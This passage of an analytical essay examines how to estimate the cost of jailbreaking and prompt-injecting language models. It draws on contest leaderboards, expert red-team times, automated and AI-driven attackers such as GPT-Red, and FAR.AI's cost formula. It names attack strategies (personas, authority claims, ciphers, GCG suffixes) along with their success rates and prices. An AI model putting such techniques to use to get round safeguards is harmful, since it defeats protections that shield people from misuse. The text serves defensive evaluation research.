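Li and colleagues summarise their results as a success rate of over 70% for human attackers against defences that had reported single-digit rates for automated attacks. This fits LAT, where no single automated attack exceeded 5.8%, and CYGNET, where the 0% rate comes from its designers' own tests because Li and colleagues could not run the automated attacks on it. It doesn't fit Circuit Breakers, where the human success rate was well below 70%, or DERTA, which the automated attacks had already broken.

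The average time of successful attacks also did not vary consistently with the success rates, possibly because it leaves out the time spent on failures. If each unbroken request took one full 30-minute session, the testers spent about 42 minutes per successful attack on Circuit Breakers and 17 on DERTA. With two failed sessions per unbroken request, the figure for Circuit Breakers would be about 70 minutes.

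In a separate test, people tried to recover dangerous biological knowledge from a model that its developers had trained to forget it. Few of the testers knew much biology, and they struggled to finish within half an hour, so Li and colleagues removed the limit and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. The testers then beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 percentage points. Keeping the half-hour limit would have made the model look more robust than it was.

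### A measured cost is an upper limit

Tests of Circuit Breakers show how much a result can depend on the attack, although the tests also differed in their details. Six automated attacks together succeeded on 8% of requests, and people with half an hour succeeded on 52%. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), two other researchers reached 100% by making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. They needed access to the model's internals, because the attack replaces words with numbers that no typed text could produce. Nasr and colleagues later reached 100% with ordinary text.

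Let c(a) be the cost of reaching a given goal with attack a. A determined attacker would like to use the cheapest attack there is, but a test covers only the attacks that somebody tried. The cheapest attack in a test can't cost less than the cheapest attack overall:

min c(a) over attacks tried ≥ min c(a) over all attacks.

Apart from measurement error, a measured cost is an upper limit on the cost of the best attack. An attacker who doesn't know that attack may spend more than the measured cost, because they have to find it or buy it. A contest winner may also have been lucky, in which case an equally skilled person would usually need longer.

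If nobody succeeds, the contest sets no upper limit on the effort an attack needs, and the lower limit from the rule of three can become irrelevant as soon as someone finds a better method. The same applies to recent models' resistance to large sets of static attacks, and to any rise in the hours that experts need.

The cost of an attack can also fall while the defended system stays the same. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new attack algorithms for models whose internals the attacker can see. The best earlier automated method had broken MetaSecAlign in 82% of cases, and a new one broke it in 100% with the same amount of computing. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a model that serves as a filter, the success rate rose from 48% to 80%. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known methods. An estimate of attacker cost based on the earlier methods would have been too high.

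### Do past failures justify a standard discount?

Seven of nine defences failed wholly or partly in 2018, all 13 in 2020 and all 12 in 2025. These published counts probably exaggerate how often defences fail, because researchers are more likely to write up a defence they have broken than one they couldn't break. The counts are therefore a weak basis for dividing every contest estimate by some fixed number to allow for better attacks.

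The three studies are less vulnerable to this bias than a collection of separate papers would be. Tramèr and colleagues reported on all 13 defences they initially selected, but they chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the 13 are not a random sample. Athalye and colleagues examined every ICLR 2018 defence that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system, except two with mathematical proofs. They also omitted one that made a weaker claim. If all three are counted as holding, seven of 12 defences failed. Nasr and colleagues skipped defences in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted material, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the selected scenarios. Their failure rate of 12 out of 12 therefore excludes a type of defence that would have done well, though it suits only some tasks.

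Failures were generally milder in a larger sample. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) applied the same automatic set of attacks to 49 defended image classifiers. In 48 cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the designers had reported, but the gap exceeded 10 percentage points in only 13 cases and 30 points in eight. Attacks tailored to each defence might have widened the gaps.

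Some defences for language models have also held up against adaptive attacks, mainly those that enforce a rule outside the model. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks each action an agent wants to take against fixed permissions. Progent cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The researchers describe this result as one small data point, because they used a weak model and a single attack template.

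*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model in nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A program that checked each answer before the user saw it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. By the rule of three, that attacker's chance of success per attempt was at most about 0.02%, though a different attacker might do better.

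These studies compare success rates, but a sponsor wants an estimate in hours or money. Even an unbiased failure rate would not provide one, because the conversion is not fixed. On GPT-5 Mini without added defences, the static template never worked. That result would be consistent with an attack taking any number of hours or any amount of money, and no multiplier applied to it could have predicted that the search would typically need 58 attempts in the scenarios it broke.

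Contest entrants already adapt their attacks, so the gap between static and adaptive tests is the wrong correction to apply to contest results. The 2020 study of image classifiers is a closer parallel, because nearly all the defences that failed in it had already passed some adaptive test. It supports treating a contest's estimate of attacker cost as too high by an unknown amount, but it doesn't support any particular discount.

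### Do adaptive tests assume too much?

Critics object that these tests give attackers access and patience that real ones lack. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes this case, arguing that real attackers use simple tactics to get around machine-learning systems, not the algorithms that academics study. Effort also costs money. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) holds that a defence has value if it greatly increases the computing an attack needs. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) limits the number of attempts in its tests because real attackers pay for each query and risk detection when they repeat suspicious ones.

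Some of the adaptive results depend on access that a real attacker may not have. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters, their search used each filter's confidence score, which a vendor could easily hide. They also gave their reinforcement-learning attacker the methods section of each defence's paper, and often scored its attempts using the target model's internal probabilities.

But attackers with less knowledge or access also succeeded. The search broke MELON on Llama 3.3 70B in 76% of scenarios without information about how the defence worked, and in 95% with it. The contest entrants had no description of the defences, and Li and colleagues' testers had only a chat window. Adaptive attacks need not be sophisticated either, since those of Tramèr and colleagues were simpler than the ones they replaced. If real attackers use simple tactics today, it may be because those tactics still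 work.

Researchers also disagree about whether effort should count at all. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if it makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues say that they study whether a defence can fail, not how hard it is to break, and that a few days of computing is no real barrier. That standard is sensible for deciding whether to call a defence secure, but it ignores the effort that an estimate of attacker cost has to measure. Raising the time an attack takes from 100 hours to 1,000 would deter many criminals, even though raising it from one second to ten would deter nobody.

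Adapting to a defence can take substantial resources. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) adapted several attacks to a filter that blocks unnatural text. The attacks still worked, but less often and with more computing. Some defences, though, only cause delays that are easy to outlast. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defences meant to stop people from retraining a downloadable model for harmful purposes. Harmfulness rose as the retraining continued in all 72 runs with a defended model. An attacker who has downloaded the model can let the training run for longer, and the developer can't stop them by closing an account.

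A reasonable estimate of attacker cost includes access and effort, instead of assuming that every attacker has them or that none does. For an attacker who only copies old prompts from the internet, the static success rate may be the right one to use, at least until an adapted attack appears online.

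## How much do skill and automation change the estimate?

Two attackers with the same access and the same time can have very different chances of success if one is more skilled or has better tools. A contest's totals combine the results of such attackers. Leaderboards, timed tests by experts and experiments with AI attackers give some idea of how much skill and tools matter.

### How unequal entrants are

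In the 2025 agent challenge, the average entrant had about 31 breaks. The five leaders had 924 each and tenth place had 835, according to Gray Swan. The top ten, about 0.5% of entrants, therefore account for roughly 14% of all breaks. Because 924 was probably the maximum, the leaderboard doesn't show how many more breaks the leaders could have found.

Judging by their prize money, the five who tied were not equally good at everything. The fourth-ranked person won $9,262 in total and the fifth won $3,659, although their prizes for overall rank differed by only $250. Bounties for being first to break a model probably explain some of the remaining gap. If so, finding new attacks and collecting many breaks are partly separate skills, and attacker cost depends more on the first.

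In the indirect prompt injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues report that the top 50 people account for about 88% of both the breaks and the attempts. That averages roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 breaks for each of the 50, and 80 attempts and 2.5 breaks for each of the other 414. Both groups succeeded on about 3.2% of attempts, so the top 50 seem to have achieved more breaks by making more attempts, not by succeeding more often. But the 50 people with the most breaks may not be the 50 with the most attempts. The most active people may also have moved on to harder targets after finishing the easy ones, which would lower their success rate.

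The attacks that worked in many scenarios give better evidence of unequal skill. One person wrote all 63 of the simulation-themed attacks, which worked in more scenarios than any other family. Three other people each wrote one of the next three families. Dziemian and colleagues grouped attacks by similar wording, which makes each family more likely to have a single author, but the most reusable discovery still seems to have come from one of the 464 entrants. Without that person, the contest might have made reusable attacks look much more expensive.

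### Why the average entrant is a poor stand-in

A determined attacker can hire somebody better than the average entrant. Suppose that 190 of 200 entrants would each need 10,000 hours on average to break a system, and the other ten would each need 50. The average across all entrants is about 9,500 hours. Early in the contest, the constant-hazard estimate, which divides everyone's total hours by the number of breaks, would give about 910 hours. Both figures are far above the 50 hours an expert would need on average.

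In general, if entrant i has hazard λ_i, then

average of 1/λ_i ≥ 1/(average λ_i) ≥ 1/(largest λ_i),

and the three are equal only if everyone is equally skilled.

An attacker who can hire any of these people should compare them by hourly pay divided by hazard. An expert who charges ten times as much as a beginner but works 200 times as fast costs one-twentieth as much for the same work. Experts' high pay therefore protects a system only if pay rises with skill about as steeply as speed does.

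Some attackers can't find an expert or wouldn't recognise one. A criminal with a beginner's skills working alone would need 10,000 hours in this example, so the pooled estimate of 910 hours is wrong for this attacker too. Organisers would give more useful estimates by publishing separate figures for beginners and experts instead of a single average.

### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) timed its own experts on two models released six months apart. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and over 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long. AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested.

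The two times cover different work. On the first model, the expert found and applied a publicly known vulnerability, so that time excludes the original discovery. On the second, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. Both times are relevant to an attacker who starts when the model is released, but the 40-fold difference would shrink quickly if the new jailbreak became public and the developer did not patch it.

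The times also leave out what the experts had learned beforehand. Xander Davies leads the institute's red team, which attacks systems to test them. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) says the attackers develop more sophisticated methods each time the defenders make progress. The team that spent 7 hours on the second model may therefore have been better than the team that spent 10 minutes on the first. If so, the safeguards improved more than the 40-fold increase in time suggests. AISI expects a novice to need "far longer" than 7 hours but gives no estimate.

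Expert times also vary by subject and company:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours | about 30 |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 |

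A developer who publishes only the time for biological misuse could thus give an estimate 30 times too high for someone seeking another kind of harmful help from the same model. AISI found that even within a single subject, models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. Davies attributes the differences mainly to how much companies invest in safeguards for particular subjects. Models whose weights anyone can download remain much easier to attack, because the attacker can remove their safeguards and the developer can't patch a copy on someone else's computer.

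The ratios are very uncertain because AISI has not published how many people took part in each test, how much their times varied or how experienced they were. If each time in the first row is one person's time to a first break, and a break was equally likely at every moment until it happened, a 95% confidence interval for the 40-fold ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since the time needed to apply a known attack is fairly predictable. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the institute is working on better ones.

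The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May, gives a newer figure of about six hours for Davies's team to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This is much longer than the 10 minutes that non-biological requests took on one model in 2025, so companies may have extended their stronger safeguards to hacking. But the models differ, and six hours could mean one person's labour or the time a whole team spent. AISI does not appear to have published new expert times by late November 2026.

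### What automation added on Crucible

Dreadnode, a security company, runs a free site called Crucible, where people try to make language models reveal secrets or break other rules. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of Crucible's challenges. Users could type attacks into a chat window or write programs to send them.

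Effort was again very uneven. The median user made 18 attempts, the average was 128, and one person made 37,698. About 41% of users never solved a challenge.

Mulla and colleagues counted each pair of user and challenge once, however many attempts the user made. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. The success rate was 76.9% with full automation and 63.1% with a mixture of automated and manual work. Only 347 pairs, about 5%, involved any automation.

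These success rates do not account for the number of attempts, which was much higher in automated sessions. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8 per manual one. The first figure must be too high, because 868 automated sessions of that length would contain almost twice as many attempts as the whole data set. The totals suggest an average closer to 70. A vendor that limits attempts or closes suspicious accounts could remove much of this advantage.

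People working by hand were often faster when they succeeded. On one secret-extraction challenge, manual solutions took 3.9 minutes and automated ones took 25.8. But on a challenge with a chatbot connected to a database, automated solutions took 82 minutes and manual ones took 167. These times are only a rough guide because parts of the paper conflict. For instance, its main table shows no manual success on the database challenge, even though the paper reports a manual time for it. The times also include any breaks people took and exclude everyone who failed.

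### Did better users simply choose automation?

The results don't support the idea that automated users did better because they chose easier challenges. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. Based on the paper's table, automated users would have solved an estimated 48% if they had only matched the manual success rate on each challenge they tried. That is almost the same as the overall manual rate and far below the 69.5% they achieved.

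Differences between the users could still explain much of the gap. People who write attack programs probably know more about security than the average user and are probably more determined. Mulla and colleagues did not adjust for skill, but they could partly do so with their existing records by comparing the same people's results with and without automation on similar challenges. Giving automation tools to a random half of the users would be a better test.

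The comparison also depends on how the researchers identified automation, which they had to infer from the logs. They first labeled sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions of ten or fewer as manual. People who gave up after three tries therefore counted as manual failures, while those who kept trying were more likely to be labeled automated.

Other effects make automation look less effective. People who solve a challenge in five tries have no reason to write a program, so they count as manual successes. People who turn to automation after failing by hand use it on their hardest cases, which may be why the mixed approach did worse than full automation. It is unclear which effects are larger, so the 22-point gap shows that users who automate are more dangerous, but not how much automation would help a particular attacker.

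Stronger evidence of what automation can do comes from an automated attack that AISI announced in February 2026. For hundreds of dollars, it beat classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to break them. But counting only running costs can understate an attack's cost, because skilled people must first spend time developing the tools.

### What happens when attackers get stronger models

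In many automated attacks, one language model writes the attacks on another. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested over 500 pairs of attacking and target models, using two methods that imitate human attackers. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

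More capable models were better attackers, and their average success rate rose roughly in a straight line with their scores. Against a given target, success dropped sharply when the target was more capable than the attacker. To describe this, Panfilov and colleagues converted scores and success rates to log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, the capability gap is

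δ = logit(a) − logit(t),

and the fitted curve is

logit(ASR) = kδ + b.

The median curve across targets has k = 1.5 and b = −0.7. For a target that scores 80%, it predicts an ASR of about 11% for an attacker that scores 62%, 33% for one that scores 80%, and 63% for one that scores 90%. A contest result can therefore become outdated when attackers get a better model, even if the target stays the same. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger downloadable model appears.

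The same curve implies that an attacker whose ability stays fixed will do worse against each new generation of targets. Panfilov and colleagues forecast this for human attackers by assuming that a human scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The forecast is weak because an exam score doesn't measure attacking skill, and because people learn from one target to the next and can use AI models themselves. Among the attacking models, success correlated more closely with social science scores than with science and engineering scores, perhaps because persuasion matters.

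Safety training can outweigh the capability gap. Three early Llama models resisted attackers far more capable than themselves, and the researchers left them out of the general curve. Contest data show a much weaker link between a target's capability and its robustness. In AISI's analysis of the 2025 challenge, capability explained only about 10% of the variation, and Dziemian and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation. One possible reason is that the most capable targets in Panfilov and colleagues' experiments outscored every attacker, so the attackers may have been too weak to find flaws that skilled people might have found.

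### An AI attacker compared with contest entrants

OpenAI has since compared AI attackers with people directly, using the scenarios from the indirect prompt injection contest and GPT-5.1 as the target (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the target, its average success rate was roughly the same as the human entrants'. It did better when it could test its attacks on the target first. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI made by training GPT-5.5 to attack other models, did much better still.

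Matching the human average means that a beginner with access to a model like GPT-5.5 no longer needs an average entrant's skill. Matching the best entrants is harder, and Wallace and colleagues say that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put downloadable models four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. If that is still true, attackers will soon be able to run a comparable model on their own machines, where no vendor can monitor them.

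Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-Red also shows a weakness in the capability-gap formula. GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, so the two should have similar general ability, yet GPT-Red is a far better attacker. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that a general test might miss the effect of training a model specifically to attack.

That training helped most on hard targets. Wallace and colleagues gave both models ten tasks that involved stealing data through a coding agent. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to succeed. A contest with mostly easy targets could therefore make skilled and unskilled attackers look much more alike than they would be against a well-defended system.

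OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model's results depend heavily on who is attacking. None of the human attacks from the contest worked on it; the one apparent success was a grading error. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded. But when tested on sets of strong attacks that OpenAI had held back from training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of them, depending on the set. An estimate based only on the human attacks would have missed these weaknesses.

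Few attackers could build something like GPT-Red today. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent main models. GPT-Red also often had access to the target's full response and the probabilities the target assigned to its words, which outsiders usually can't get. It is more realistic to assume that an ordinary criminal would use a ready-made model, but an estimate for a well-funded government should allow for a specially trained one.

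## How can the search for an attack be priced in money or computing?

When a program sends the attacks, each attempt has a billed cost, so an analyst can price the search without guessing how long anyone worked. FAR.AI did this in July 2026 for its AI Security Leaderboard, which ranks models by how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations an attack needs, so very different kinds of attack can be compared on the same scale.

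### How FAR.AI searched

Timm and colleagues built each candidate attack around a core strategy for presenting the harmful request, such as hiding it in a document the model has to complete. They added extras like a persona or a claim of authority. Each attack also used at most one transformation of the text, such as a simple cipher, and some included a fixed follow-up message. A program assembled 1,000 candidates at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly.

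Running every candidate on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so testing had three stages, scored separately for each model and domain. The first stage used eight requests, and a candidate advanced if it worked on at least four. The second used 24 new requests, and a candidate advanced if it worked on at least half. The third used all 72 requests in the domain, and candidates that worked on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

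| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert candidates | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The counts understate the expert's advantage, because the expert had half as many candidates. On Grok, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, and on Gemini the figures were 46% and 1.8%. An attacker drawing at random would therefore need to try about 16 candidates on Grok and 56 on Gemini to find one that works, while an attacker with the expert's list would need to try one or two.

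The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random candidates, but more efficiently. Both tended to do well in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave says that experts avoid stacking several versions of the same trick, combine different kinds of strategy, and know from earlier work which phrasings work on models. Since one person wrote the expert's list, it is unclear how well another expert would have done.

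The automatic judge missed 24% of real successes, so it probably made universal jailbreaks look rarer than they were. If the misses were random, a candidate would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the judge missed 33%, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67%. The misses can't have been entirely random, because ten of the expert's candidates passed the biology test on Grok 4.3, an older model. Still, the judge may partly explain why nobody found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini. Stronger filters are another likely reason, since both services blocked over 80% of plain biology requests before the model could answer.

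### The cost formula

The average costs in the table are the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Multiplying back, the whole random search cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Timm and colleagues point out that a real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so they also estimate the cost for someone who tests candidates in random order and stops at the first confirmed success:

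cost = c × [K + s(M − K)] × (n/W) × r.

The price per attempt, c, comes from the number of tokens used and the vendor's prices.

The bracketed term is the average number of attempts per candidate. The attacker screens each candidate with K = 8 attempts and drops it if fewer than half work. For the share s of candidates that survive, the attacker extends the test to M = 103 attempts. M comes from a standard calculation of how many attempts it takes to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time.

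The third factor is the number of candidates the attacker goes through. The pool has n candidates, and W is the number of universal jailbreaks among them, each weighted by its chance of passing both tests. A jailbreak that works on exactly 75% of requests has a weight of a little over a third, and one that works on 90% has full weight.

The last factor, r, corrects for near-duplicates. The overlap between two jailbreaks is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that either uses, ignoring techniques common to the whole pool. If all successes have equal weight, r is 1 plus the average, across successes, of each one's total overlap with the others. It equals 1 when no two successes overlap.

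Suppose a pool has 100 candidates and each attempt costs 5 cents. Ninety candidates fail the screen, six pass it but fail confirmation, and four pass both. Screening takes 8 attempts per candidate and confirmation takes another 95 for the 10% that pass, so the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate. The attacker tests an average of 100/4 = 25 candidates per success, which costs $21.88. If two of the four successes use the same technique and the other two each use a different one, r is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5, and the estimate rises to $32.81. With the same r, an attacker who skipped the screen and made 103 attempts on every candidate would spend $193.

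### Why the average and the estimate differ

Without r, the formula gives the average cost per jailbreak. In the invented case, testing all 100 candidates costs $87.50 and finds four jailbreaks, or $21.88 each. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak should also expect to pay $21.88, for the same reason that total hours divided by breaks estimates the time to a first break.

The near-duplicate correction is harder to justify. An attacker who tries candidates in random order reaches the first of four successes equally soon whether or not the four resemble each other. The correction also grows with the number of successes, so the estimate depends on how many candidates the researchers tested. If the invented pool were ten times larger, with the same proportions and the same average overlap, r would rise from 1.5 to 7.5 and the estimate from $33 to $164, although the attacker's task would be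 the same.

Overlap between jailbreaks matters after a patch. If the developer blocks a technique that most known jailbreaks depend on, the attacker may have to start almost from scratch. It would be clearer to report this cost of replacing a jailbreak separately.

The estimated cost depends heavily on the method. In the four domains where random search succeeded, the formula gives $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports an average of $24 for Grok's cyber domain, where the formula gives $206. Cyber is Grok's weakest domain by the average but the strongest of the four by the formula. The $24 is lower than Grok's overall average of $58 because a jailbreak that works in several domains counts in each of them but only once in the overall figure. The averages are probably the better guide for an attacker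 who wants one jailbreak and searches at random.

The formula's cost estimates also depend heavily on how the attacker tests candidates. For Gemini, the median estimate across domains is $3,300 with no screening, $285 with three screening attempts per candidate and $979 with 30. Raising the bar for a universal jailbreak lowers the estimated cost, although jailbreaks that clear a higher bar must be rarer. This is because confirmation, as the formula calculates it, takes 142 attempts with a bar of 60% but only 25 with a bar of 90%, and the reduction outweighs the longer search.

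### Does the $14,200 bound hold up?

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues state with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. They observed no successes, and their formula gives an infinite cost when W, the number of successes, is zero, so they set W to 3, following the rule of three.

The same $14,200 appears for Grok and Gemini in biology, and for attackers with and without screening. The printed formula doesn't explain this, because it multiplies by each model's own price per attempt. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30 during the July tests, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum. An attempt would cost the same on both models only if Sol used 1.7 to 2 times as many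 tokens.

Grok's figure is even harder to reconcile. Its random search cost about $3,700 for at least 40,000 attempts, an average of at most about 9 cents each. Without screening, the formula requires 103 × 1,000/3, or about 34,000 attempts, which would cost at most about $3,100 at that price.

Screening should lower the bound too. If hardly any candidates pass the screen, the attacker makes about eight attempts per candidate instead of 103, so the cost should fall to about a thirteenth. If $14,200 is right without screening, the bound with screening should be around $1,100. But in Timm and colleagues' sensitivity test, the bound stays between $13,900 and $14,200 whether the attacker uses 0 or 30 screening attempts.

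FAR.AI seems to have applied the same ceiling to every case without a success. This affects its claim that the cost of breaking these models varies more than a hundredfold, but not which models were strongest, since Fable 5 and Sol had no universal jailbreaks and the other two had many. $14,200 is about 245 times $58, while $1,100 is about 19 times $58. The true gap could be far larger than either, because $14,200 and $1,100 are both lower bounds.

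The wording is also too strong, because the rule of three bounds only the average cost of a search. If the average were exactly $14,200, one attacker in ten would succeed by spending about $1,500 or less.

More basically, the bound covers only random draws from FAR.AI's pool of techniques. Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to the target's responses, because running such searches for so many candidates and requests would have been too expensive. They therefore excluded boundary point jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's inexpensive automated attack on classifiers. An adaptive search can cost more per candidate and still be cheaper overall if the random search would never have succeeded.

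FAR.AI's experience confirms that the two strongest models can be broken. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that finding a universal jailbreak for models like these takes his team on the order of weeks. The $14,200 is therefore at best a lower bound on the cost of one method.

### Risk plotted against computing

An attempt can be a template that a program fills in instantly or the result of a long calculation. Ehghaghi and colleagues make such attempts comparable by estimating the operations each one needs. Running a language model takes roughly

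2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

operations, so a model with 8 billion parameters uses about 4 trillion to write an answer of 250 tokens. They add up the operations of the target model, the judge that grades each answer, and any model that helps write the attack.

A risk-compute curve plots the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds against the average computing spent per request. As the attacker's allowance rises from one attempt to ten, the curve moves right and upwards. Once an attack succeeds, no more computing is spent on that request. The main summary figure is the average computing per request at which the success share first reaches 50%.

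Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three attacks. JailBroken picks one of eight templates at random. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the prompt based on the target's answer. GCG adds a string of symbols to the request and improves it using the target's internal calculations, comparing 128 variants at each step. The table shows the share of requests for which each attack succeeded within ten attempts, and the computing needed for 50% risk, in trillions of operations.

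| Target model | JailBroken | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B after preference training (DPO) | 67%; 41 | 75%; 80 | 52%; 521 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94%; 23 | 97%; 39 | 73%; 400 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86%; 21 | 98%; 31 | 36%; not reached |

PAIR breaks the most requests on all three models, but JailBroken reaches 50% success with about half to two-thirds of the computing. The better choice depends on the attacker's goal. On Tulu3, an attacker who wants to break half the requests needs less computing with JailBroken's templates, while one who wants to break 70% within ten attempts needs PAIR, because the templates level off at 67%. Ranking the attacks by success rate alone, or by computing alone, would lead one of these attackers to the wrong choice.

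The computing figure is an average over all requests, including those the attack fails to break. Dividing it by the share of requests broken, as in *TRACE*'s formula, gives the computing per success. At 50% risk this doubles the figure, so JailBroken needs about 82 trillion operations per success on Tulu3.

The estimate also depends on whether researchers count the computing used by the judge model. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per answer, which takes 32 trillion operations. That is eight times what a target of the same size uses to write a 250-token answer, so grading accounts for almost 90% of the computing in a template attempt. One GCG step takes about seven times as much computing as a template attempt if grading is included, and about 50 times as much if it is not. An attacker who reads the answers avoids the computing for grading but spends time on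 it.

The ratios are more reliable than the absolute figures. The published formulas give about 246 trillion operations for a single GCG attempt on an 8-billion-parameter model and 36 trillion for a JailBroken attempt. Yet the reported computing for 50% risk on the original Tulu3 model, before any safety training, is 59 and 9 trillion operations, about a quarter of the computing needed for one attempt. The ratio between the two attacks is nearly the same in both calculations.

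Larger models took more computing to break, but that doesn't always mean they were more resistant to attack. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (7 billion), the computing needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold under GCG and 2.8-fold under JailBroken. Part of this increase is because larger models take more computing to run. JailBroken's success rate after ten attempts fell only from 99% to 94%.

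An attacker can save some computing by developing attacks on a small model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3-8B. The strings succeeded on 15% of requests within ten attempts, but the success rate soon levelled off, so more computing of the same kind would probably have raised it little.

All of these results stop at ten attempts, so "not reached" is a censored observation, although Ehghaghi and colleagues record it as an infinite cost. GCG improves its string gradually, so ten steps may be far too few to measure how well it works. The models are small, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. None had the separate filters that protect the leading commercial models, so the curves are weak evidence of what it would cost to break those commercial models.

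### What dollars and computing leave out

The dollar cost of a search changes with the vendor's prices. On 21 August 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol by 20% for input and a third for output, which made the same search cheaper even if the safeguards hadn't changed. The number of computing operations doesn't depend on prices, but outsiders can't count the operations inside a closed model, and an attacker who uses one pays by the token.

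Neither measure includes the accounts an attacker may lose. Gleave considers bans a weak defence at present because resellers make new accounts easy to get. He suggests requiring a deposit, perhaps $500, before a customer can use the latest model. If banned customers lost their deposits, a single ban would cost an attacker more than the average universal jailbreak on either Grok or Gemini.

Human labour is a much larger omission. FAR.AI's dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. To build it, the researchers had to collect and adapt dozens of techniques, write the test requests and grading criteria, and check the judge against 600 hand-labelled answers. The figures also put no price on the expert's experience. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* accordingly says that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices.

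Timm and colleagues say the figures still provide a meaningful relative comparison for attackers without the toolkit. That holds for the order of the models but not for the ratios between their costs. Gemini's average of $278 is almost five times Grok's $58. If an attacker first had to spend $10,000 on building tools, the totals would be $10,278 and $10,058, a difference of about 2%. *TRACE* summarises a defence as the cost per successful attack with the defence divided by the cost without it, and leaving out a large fixed cost would exaggerate that ratio too.

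Labour accounts for an even larger share of the cost in the tests on small models. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor to run GCG on 200 requests. If renting the processor costs $1 an hour, each request costs at most 5 cents. If a programmer costs $100 an hour, one hour of their time costs as much as running GCG on at least 2,000 requests.

For the strongest commercial models, Gleave's estimate of weeks may be more informative than the $14,200 bound. Three weeks of full-time work at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $12,000 before API charges, and several times that if he meant a team. For the weaker models, $58 or $278 is a realistic cost for an attacker who gets a finished toolkit from someone else.

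## What can be borrowed from ordinary computer security?

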